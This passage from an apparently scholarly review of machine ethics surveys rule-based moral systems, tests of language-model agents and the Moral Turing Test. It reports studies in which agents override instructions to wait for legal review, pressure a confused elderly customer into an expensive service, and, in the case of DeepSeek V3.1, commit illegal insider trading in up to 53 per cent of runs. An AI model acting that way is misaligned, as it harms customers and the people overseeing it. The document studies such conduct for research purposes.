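Some of the older systems had this on a small scale. MedEthEx derived its verdicts from four explicit clauses and could show which clause had decided a case. Those systems also suggest a limit to the proposal. Dennis and Fisher's smart home applied the principle of double effect correctly to the facts as its programmers had described them, and would have left people in a burning building. Kierans and colleagues recognise this difficulty and call it the feature problem. Before a model can apply a norm, it has to identify which features of the situation matter, and a test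 can reward it only for identifying features that the test's designers thought of.

### From stated judgement to conduct

The AI agents in MoReBench's cases are fictional characters, and the model under test writes a justification for what they should do without having to act on it.

Nunes and colleagues (2024), in a study described by Kierans and colleagues, gave language models one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another about concrete violations of them. The models were consistent within each questionnaire, but the values they endorsed in the first conflicted with their judgements in the second, even though neither required them to act. In the experiment on honesty with Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, training the model to state ethical principles also made its reports more honest, so what a model says about ethics and what it does can change together.

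Libert and colleagues tested conduct directly in September 2026. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the role of an agent with a single decision to make:

- An environmental monitor detects a chemical leak and can start an emergency intervention, but its instructions are to wait for legal review.
- A support agent can recommend a more expensive service to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost.
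- A financial company's assistant can answer a customer's question about data policy or, as its instructions prefer, send her a link.

Both choices are defensible in each case, and the researchers looked for a coherent policy rather than scoring which choice a model made. They defined a coherent policy as one that stays the same when only the wording changes and responds when something morally relevant changes. They wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also wrote versions with a clear answer, in which everyone affected and everyone in authority wanted the same thing, and ran 50 of these versions 20 times each. The total was 10,500 runs per model.

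Four measures summarise the results. Stability, S, is high when the five wordings produce the same rate of action. Monotonicity, M, checks whether that rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise. It is roughly the net change divided by the total movement, so a model that went from 10 per cent to 60, back to 40 and up to 80 would score 70/110, or 0.64. If p is the rate of action at a given level of seriousness, decisiveness is

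D = 1 − 4 × (average of p(1 − p))

which is 1 for a model that always or never acts and 0 for one that acts half the time. The last measure, P, is 1 if the model always chooses correctly in the versions with a clear answer and 0 if it does no better than chance. The overall score is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, so a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero.

| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Elderly customer | Largest change from rewording (points) |
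|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 |

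The most striking results are in the last column. At one level of seriousness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another, although the morally relevant facts were the same. This was the worst of the model's 15 results, so it is not typical, but eight of the nine models had at least one change of more than 50 points. A good result in one scenario also did not predict a good result in another, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 0.99 and 0.21 show.

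The models responded to what was at stake. Monotonicity was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Claude Sonnet recommended the service 96 per cent of the time when the extra cost to the elderly customer was a trivial fee, but 2 per cent of the time when it was half her monthly pension.

Decisiveness is the most questionable of the four measures. When two options are equally good, choosing at random can be sensible. A random choice would have let Winfield's robot rescue somebody, yet it would score zero on this measure. Libert and colleagues also calculate D from rates averaged over the five wordings. A model that always answered the customer under some wordings and never under others would therefore lose marks for both stability and decisiveness, even though it responded consistently to each prompt.

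A high score does not establish moral competence either. A program that could recognise a manager's authorisation, and acted only when it had one, could get full marks without representing anybody's interests. Libert and colleagues accept this and call their conditions a floor. Their three scenarios are too few to support the broad claim that language-model agents are not yet the kind of thing that anyone can align with human values. The scenarios do show that one test with one wording is a poor guide to how an agent will behave.

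Settings unrelated to morality can affect a model's behaviour as much as wording does. Libert and colleagues repeated an existing test in which an agent can commit illegal insider trading, and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 per cent of runs at the lowest temperature and 53.3 per cent at an intermediate one. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature.

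These tests record what the agents did but not what they would have said was right. An agent that recommends the expensive service under one wording but not another may be acting against a settled judgement, or it may not have one. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking the same model, in all five wordings, what the agent ought to do and comparing its answers with its actions. If the answers stayed the same while the actions varied, the model would have a settled judgement but fail to act on it consistently. If both varied together, better moral arguments from the model would not be evidence of better conduct.

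Libert and colleagues suggest that if a model has an underlying policy that its surface behaviour obscures, training could make the behaviour more consistent. If it has no such policy, safety has to come from restrictions outside the model.

That second possibility gives the older designs a new use. Arkin's governor and the Nao robot's Ethical Layer both checked actions proposed by another controller, and neither needed that controller to be ethical. A language model could take the controller's place. *ProEthica* already uses language models within SIROCCO's older framework, but it only analyses cases, and a person checks what the models extract. An agent that had to act quickly could not wait for that check. If a language model also described the scene for a governor, a change of wording might alter the description, and the governor would then apply its rules correctly to the wrong facts.

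## What these experiments can and cannot show

Researchers have tested nearly every one of these systems in a different way, and have not tested some of them at all. The table lists each system, whose moral verdicts it relied on and how it performed.

| System | What was built | Source of the verdicts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA's moral deliberation | A design | None | None | None |
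| CareBot | A simulated care robot | Its designers | Demonstration of routine care | No moral results |
| Truth-Teller | A program that compares two dilemmas | None given; ethicists graded its texts | 20 comparisons | Average grades just over 6 out of 10 |
| SIROCCO | A program that finds precedents | An engineers' review board | Predicting what the board cited | Better than a full-text search |
| MoralDM | A program that chooses between two actions | Majorities in psychology experiments | 16 scenarios; a second test used eight of them | 15 of 16 matches; eight of eight in the second test |
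| MedEthEx | An advisory program | Ethicists | Four training cases | A rule that also decides 14 other cases |
| Nao medication reminder | A humanoid robot with a learned principle | Ethicists | Demonstration | Reminds patients and notifies the overseer |
| GenEth | A tool that infers duties and principles | Ethicists | 28 questions for five ethicists | 88% agreement |
| Guarini's network | A trained neural network | Answers supplied with the cases | Sorting cases | Sorts cases but cannot state a rule |
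| E-puck robot | A robot with a consequence engine | Its designers | 33 runs with two robots in danger | Saved at least one in 19 |
| Nao with an Ethical Layer | A humanoid robot with a simulator | Its designers, following Asimov | Four experiments | Followed the intended priorities |
| EPFL robots | Evolved robots, mostly simulated | None; selection rewarded foraging | 500 populations | Sharing followed Hamilton's rule |
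| Ethical protocols | A method of specification | The designer | Three imagined phones | Sorted them as intended |
| Ethical governor | A prototype for a simulated drone | Laws of war, plus a table of acceptable harm | Demonstration scenarios | Applied its rules correctly |
| Aircraft agent | A program that ranks emergency plans | Its designers | Model checking | Always chose the best-ranked plan, given its beliefs |
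| Voting system for cars | A model of 1.3 million voters | Moral Machine players | 3,000 simulated dilemmas | 98% agreement with a simulated vote between two options |
| Delphi | A specially trained language model | Online workers | Examples kept out of its training | 93% agreement |
| Recent language models | General-purpose models | Philosophers, in MoReBench | 500 of the benchmark's 1,000 dilemmas | Met about half the criteria on weighing considerations |

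### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

A result can be good evidence for a modest claim about a system without being evidence for a bolder one. Readers might make six claims about the systems in the table, and each needs different evidence.

1. *Somebody can specify the principle.* The evidence is a statement exact enough for different people to apply it in the same way. Turilli's protocols get about this far, although his formula for privacy leaves out part of what consent means. LIDA's moral deliberation is also at this level, because its designers described the steps but nobody ran them.
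2. *The program runs.* The evidence is output from a working system. CareBot, the medication reminder, the ethical governor and both of Winfield's robots support this claim. So does the aircraft agent, with a proof that covers every case in its model. The EPFL robots ran too, and confirmed a theory about evolution, which is a different matter from moral judgement.
3. *It agrees with chosen judges.* The evidence is agreement on new cases with people who did not help to build the system. SIROCCO, MoralDM, GenEth, Delphi and the recent language models all have some. Truth-Teller has a weaker form, since its judges graded essays instead of giving verdicts. Guarini's network learned to match the answers it received, but MedEthEx had no outside check on its 14 new verdicts, and the voting system had only simulated voters.
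4. *It reproduces the human process.* The evidence has to include how people reach their verdicts and where they go wrong. LIDA has some for simple tasks of attention, but none for moral decisions. MoralDM was built to support this claim and has only matching verdicts to offer.
5. *It acts acceptably outside the test.* The evidence is conduct in situations that the designers neither chose nor foresaw. Delphi and the language-model agents have come closest to facing such situations, and the results count against them.
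6. *It is a moral agent.* No system in the table has evidence for this, and philosophers disagree about what the evidence would be.

The fourth and fifth claims are independent, because people sometimes behave badly and a machine can behave well without reasoning as people do.

### How much of the field has had a test

The shortage of tests extends well beyond these systems. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases and followed up references, finding 49 papers that described 48 machines. They included any design detailed enough to build, so 48 is not a count of working systems.

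Over half the papers in the survey had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were split about equally between tests and formal proofs. So at most about a quarter of the papers compared a system's behaviour with an outside standard. The survey lists no evaluation for LIDA's moral model and only example scenarios for Turilli's protocols, Arkin's governor and EthEl.

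These figures may slightly overstate how much testing was done. Tolmeijer and colleagues class CareBot as tested against laws, but Madl and Franklin only proposed drawing tests from legal cases and reported no results. The classification did have some outside checking, as the survey's writers sent a draft to 45 researchers who had written the original papers. Of the 18 who replied, 12 suggested changes or extra citations, most of them minor.

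The survey also found that few authors released their code, which makes their experiments difficult to repeat. Only about 35 per cent of the machines explained their output, so nobody could assess the others by their justifications, the method Moor preferred.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also found no benchmarks for checking whether a system worked. They asked for collections of typical cases in each field, with answers that the field's experts accept. MoReBench has since provided something similar for language models, but its dilemmas come from many parts of life, and its philosophers are experts in moral reasoning rather than in a particular field such as nursing or engineering.

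Cognitive architectures, which model the whole mind, have an even thinner record on ethics. Cervantes, López and Cervantes (2020), in *Toward ethical cognitive architectures for the development of artificial moral agents*, cite an estimate that researchers have produced several hundred of them in 40 years. They say that agents built on current architectures are of limited use for studying ethical behaviour because they cannot process ethical information. An earlier, broader survey that José-Antonio Cervantes also worked on concluded that artificial moral agents were a long way from replacing human judgement in difficult or ambiguous situations.

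### Whose agreement counts

A researcher can compare a system's verdicts with public opinion, expert opinion or the law, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find problems with all three. People in one country may disagree about abortion or euthanasia, and a widely held view can be wrong, as when most people accepted slavery. Ethicists disagree about fundamental questions, and some philosophers doubt that ethicists have any special expertise. The law leaves much of daily life unregulated, including most lying, though nobody would want a household robot that lied all the time.

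They add that these difficulties matter less in practice than in theory, because most ordinary situations are not dilemmas and both the public and the experts largely agree about them. This is a good reason to give moral machines modest jobs, but it also makes them harder to test. Even a crude system will probably get a case right if nearly everybody agrees about it, so a high score on such cases does little to distinguish a good system from a bad one.

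Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, examines the dilemmas that researchers use to refine their systems and regards objective validation as an unsolved problem. Cervantes and colleagues think it is a common error to argue for moral machines from extreme examples such as the trolley problem. They cite critics who find such cases unrealistic and unlike the moral situations people usually face. Trolley cases remain useful to psychologists, but they are a poor guide to whether a robot will treat a confused patient decently.

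Nallur suggests developing an ethics for one domain at a time as an intermediate step. A test for a care robot could then consist mostly of situations carers regularly face, with a few on which they disagree. For those few, the researcher would need to record which answers carers gave and why, because marking a single answer as correct would hide the disagreement.

### Different processes, same verdict

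Cervantes and colleagues distinguish agents that act like people from agents that act rationally. The first kind may make mistakes, but only those that people typically make in similar situations. The second kind should be consistent and correct. A model of human reasoning should therefore not be scored on accuracy alone, and its score should fall when it gives correct answers where people typically make mistakes.

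Suppose one program counts deaths, another compares each dilemma with remembered cases, and both decide to save five people instead of one. Their agreement does not show which is closer to human thought, and neither would the same result on a hundred similar dilemmas. To choose between the programs, a researcher needs cases where they disagree. MoralDM's second test, on eight scenarios, had no case that could distinguish MoralDM from a program that always chose the option with fewer deaths.

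Human errors can help test whether a program models human reasoning. People often choose differently when the same outcome is described as lives saved instead of lives lost, so a model of their reasoning should change its answer too. Truth-Teller and MoralDM are poorly suited to showing this effect because whoever encodes a story can easily turn both descriptions into the same logical statements, which removes the difference in wording before the program starts.

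Response times are another source of evidence. MoralDM has separate modules for rules and analogies, so it could predict that people take longer to decide when the two conflict, but Dehghani and colleagues compared only its choices with people's. LIDA's tests did measure response times, but in tasks with no moral content. An experiment that recorded both choices and times in the same dilemmas would test either model much more severely.

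Cervantes and colleagues suggest modelling groups as well as individuals. Simulated agents with ethical judgement could show how corruption spreads through an organisation, or how people behave when a government imposes strict rules during a pandemic. Cervantes and colleagues think such agents would need some capacity for empathy, as well as moral emotions, so that an agent could anticipate guilt before breaking a rule. A simulation might reproduce the proportion of people who broke the rules. But agents that feared punishment and agents that anticipated guilt could produce the same proportion, so researchers would still need data about individuals to tell which motive explained people's behaviour.

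### What people do before the program starts

Only 27 per cent of the machines surveyed by Tolmeijer and colleagues processed their input automatically. For the rest, somebody had to prepare each case by hand, and in doing so usually decided what was morally relevant about it. That person deserves part of the credit when such a system gives a good answer.

Kierans and colleagues report that nobody has a unified computational account of how people identify the features that matter. In one experiment they describe, Kwon and colleagues prompted language models to pick out the important information across variations of a scenario. The method worked in controlled settings, but Kierans and colleagues do not think it extends to new situations.

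Even when a system reads ordinary text, a researcher who presents it with a dilemma has usually given it a large hint that there is a moral problem to find. A carer has to notice without such a hint, during a routine morning, that a patient who says he is fine has stopped eating.

A fairer test would describe many ordinary situations, only a few of which contained a moral problem, and ask the system to carry out a practical task in each. The researcher would count how often the system pointed out a real moral problem and how often it reported one that didn't exist. The false alarms need counting because a system that flagged every request would miss no real problems but would be impractical to use.

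### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a computer could show intelligence by conversing so well that a questioner could not tell it from a person. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted his idea in 2000 by restricting the conversation to morality. People might be able to use this test without agreeing on which moral theory is right.

A conversation, however, tests how a machine talks, so the three researchers considered a version in which a judge tries to tell a machine's actions from a human's. But a machine that never loses its temper or breaks a promise may fail this version, because the judge may recognise it by its good behaviour.

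In the comparative Moral Turing Test, a judge compares the behaviour of a human and a machine and decides which is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human overall. It is therefore not penalised for behaving better than the human, as it could be if the judge had to identify the machine. However, a machine could still pass despite doing something appalling in one case. A stricter rule would require that the judge never rate the machine as less moral in any comparison.

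An experiment with the language model GPT-4 covered both kinds of test. American adults read moral evaluations by the model and by people without knowing which were which, and rated the model's as better on most of the qualities they scored. GPT-4 therefore met the comparative standard. It failed the original test, because participants did better than chance when they then had to identify the computer's evaluations. They may have recognized its answers by their quality, as Allen and his colleagues had foreseen, or simply by their style.

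Passing the comparative test shows that readers prefer the model's writing about morality, which may matter to anyone designing an advice service, but it is weak evidence about the model's reasons. Judges cannot tell whether the model's explanation describes how it reached its verdict. People also give explanations that differ from their actual reasons. A fluent imitation of moral reasoning would do just as well on the test, which is the facsimile problem again, and a machine that could lie might do better than an honest one. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test compares answers to multiple-choice questions, so it avoids rewarding style but reveals even less about reasons.

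To learn a system's reasons for a verdict, a researcher has to change the facts of the case and compare the system's answers. Having more judges read finished answers cannot replace this. She could change one morally relevant fact, such as whether a patient has agreed to a treatment, and check that the verdict and the explanation change together. She could also change an irrelevant fact, such as the patient's name, and check that both stay the same.

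Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that the Moral Turing Test is insufficient because morality is mainly about what an agent does, and someone can discuss morality well and still behave badly. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and in 2025 he published a reply after the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared it with Turing's own test.

### Should anyone build moral machines?

Even a system with strong evidence for the fifth claim might be a bad idea. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine six reasons that machine ethicists give for their work and conclude that none justifies putting artificial moral agents on the market. Poulsen and colleagues each respond separately in a joint reply, and they do not all accept the same reasons.

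Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the argument that machines with moral reasoning are inevitable. According to that argument, robots will need moral reasoning because, as they become more autonomous, they will meet situations that matter morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that being in such a situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog is in these situations all day without reasoning about them. Similarly, a program called Corti warns a person taking a phone call that the caller may be having a heart attack, but the person still decides what to do.

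Fabio Fossa, one of the eight respondents, answers that this depends on the task. If a task requires moral agency when a human does it, handing the whole task to a machine hands over the moral part too. Ben Byford, another respondent, adds that people are sometimes too slow to take the decision back, and that passengers in a driverless car cannot be expected to stay alert. These are good replies for a car, but Corti shows that designers can often divide a task and leave the moral part with a person, so it is more useful to ask which tasks they cannot divide.

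The Andersons say that the critics have misunderstood their claim about inevitability, which is that autonomous machines whose actions have ethical significance are already arriving. They would keep humans involved wherever people disagree about the ethics. Adam Poulsen rejects the argument from inevitability but expects a shortage of carers to make moral machines necessary in healthcare. He argues that a therapy dog would be better at its work if it understood its patients' values.

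One argument for building artificial moral agents is that they would prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that preventing harm requires safe machines, and that safety seldom requires moral reasoning. If every machine capable of causing harm needed moral reasoning, so would countless internet-connected household devices, which they call "simply untenable". Byford proposes putting one moral agent at the hub that connects such devices, where it could support the safety rules for the whole network. That may be practical, but a hub that only enforces safety rules is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, so Byford partly concedes that safety doesn't require moral reasoning. Poulsen openly concedes this for surgical robots, which he thinks should be safe by design because a moral decision during an operation could injure the patient.

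**The public needs to trust them.** The critics doubt that moral reasoning would earn this trust, and think it makes more sense to trust the people who make and regulate a machine. The Andersons are closer to this view than they seem, since they do not think machines can be morally responsible and want the humans who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. A proof like the one for the aircraft agent could give people reason to rely on a machine, but it would be evidence about the designers' work.

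A machine designed to prevent immoral use by refusing immoral orders also restricts its user's freedom, and it may be wrong about an order. For example, Turilli's camera phone could stop a witness from filming an assault. Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment also showed that changing one line of code could let a robot work against people using the same predictions that had let it protect them.

The claim that artificial moral agents would reason better than people seems to require a standard of correct moral reasoning, and there is no agreement on one. Poulsen accepts that there may be no absolute moral truths, and concludes that machines should make ethical decisions only in limited, predetermined situations. Alejandro Rosas suggests, more modestly, that people often know what is right but ignore it out of self-interest, and that designers could deny a machine the freedom to do that. Such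 a machine might follow a moral standard more reliably than people do without being any better at choosing the standard. Recent language models do not yet have this advantage, since rewording a case can reverse what they do.

One argument for building artificial moral agents is that it teaches us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can accept this without changing their conclusion, because a laboratory experiment doesn't give anyone a reason to sell the machine. Winfield makes almost the same distinction between research and use. He doubts that anyone should use such machines outside the laboratory, but he hopes that the research will provide insight into what it means to be a moral agent.

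The two sides end up fairly close on this last reason. Poulsen and colleagues agree among themselves only that the scientific study of artificial moral agents has considerable value, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins mainly challenge commercial products. The remaining dispute is about particular uses, where the evidence differs from case to case. Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues surveyed ethics scholars for *Perspectives about artificial moral agents* and identified five main perspectives among them, rather than two.

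Fossa argues that words such as "agent" and "morality" come from descriptions of human beings and can create expectations that no machine meets. Someone who hears that a robot is a moral agent may assume that it cares about her, though its makers have shown only that the principle it follows usually gives the same answers as ethicists to multiple-choice questions.

### Mindless morality

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without a mind, a view they called "mind-less morality". They proposed that an agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without an immediate outside cause, and be able to change the rules by which it changes its state. In their view, such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm.

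Their proposal separates accountability from responsibility. As Tolmeijer and colleagues report it, an agent is accountable for an act if it is the source of the act and the act has moral significance. To be responsible, it must also have the right intentional states. People could therefore hold a machine accountable by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it, without blaming it.

Engineers can test whether a system meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, but the results are odd. A spam filter that learns from experience might qualify if it could cause harm by hiding a hospital's message. Winfield's e-puck robot would not qualify, because it never changed its own rules. A completed LIDA agent would qualify easily, because it would learn from every broadcast.

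The results also depend on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. A user sees the spam filter change its rules as it learns, while a programmer who can see the code sees that the learning procedure is itself a rule that never changes. An experiment can establish what the filter does at either level, but not which level is right for deciding whether the filter is an agent.

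The philosopher Kenneth Himma sets a much higher standard. He holds that an agent must be capable of intentional mental states that can produce actions. A moral agent must also be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, understand moral rules, and apply them correctly in clear cases. He thinks moral agency requires consciousness, but he does not rule out artificial agents on principle, since he counts a cloned animal as both natural and artificial.

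Experiments could provide evidence for some of Himma's conditions. GenEth applies rules correctly in many clear cases, and a working LIDA would deliberate in at least a functional sense. But whether a result counts as evidence of understanding, free choice or consciousness depends on which theory one accepts. Someone who accepts global workspace theory might take a broadcast inside a machine as a sign of consciousness. Someone who shares Torrance's view that only organisms can be conscious would reject that conclusion however well the machine performed, even if the two agreed about every measurement.

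No experiment can therefore settle whether a system is a moral agent until people agree on what would count as evidence. They disagree partly about the term's purpose. Floridi and Sanders use it to identify what to monitor and correct, whereas Himma uses it to identify what can deserve praise or blame. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the dispute by calling the systems "ethical machines". That is enough for most engineering purposes. A hospital choosing a care robot, for example, needs evidence for the fifth claim, whether or not anyone accepts the sixth.

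Robert Sparrow proposed a test for a related property, moral standing, in *The Turing triage test*. The test starts with an emergency in which somebody can save only one of two people, then replaces one of them with a machine. The machine has moral standing comparable to a human's if the choice remains the same kind of dilemma, meaning it would sometimes be reasonable to preserve the machine and let the person die. The test relies on people's judgement of the dilemma, which a charming robot might distort. Even a correct judgement would not show whether the machine is a moral agent, since a newborn baby has moral standing but cannot yet make moral decisions.
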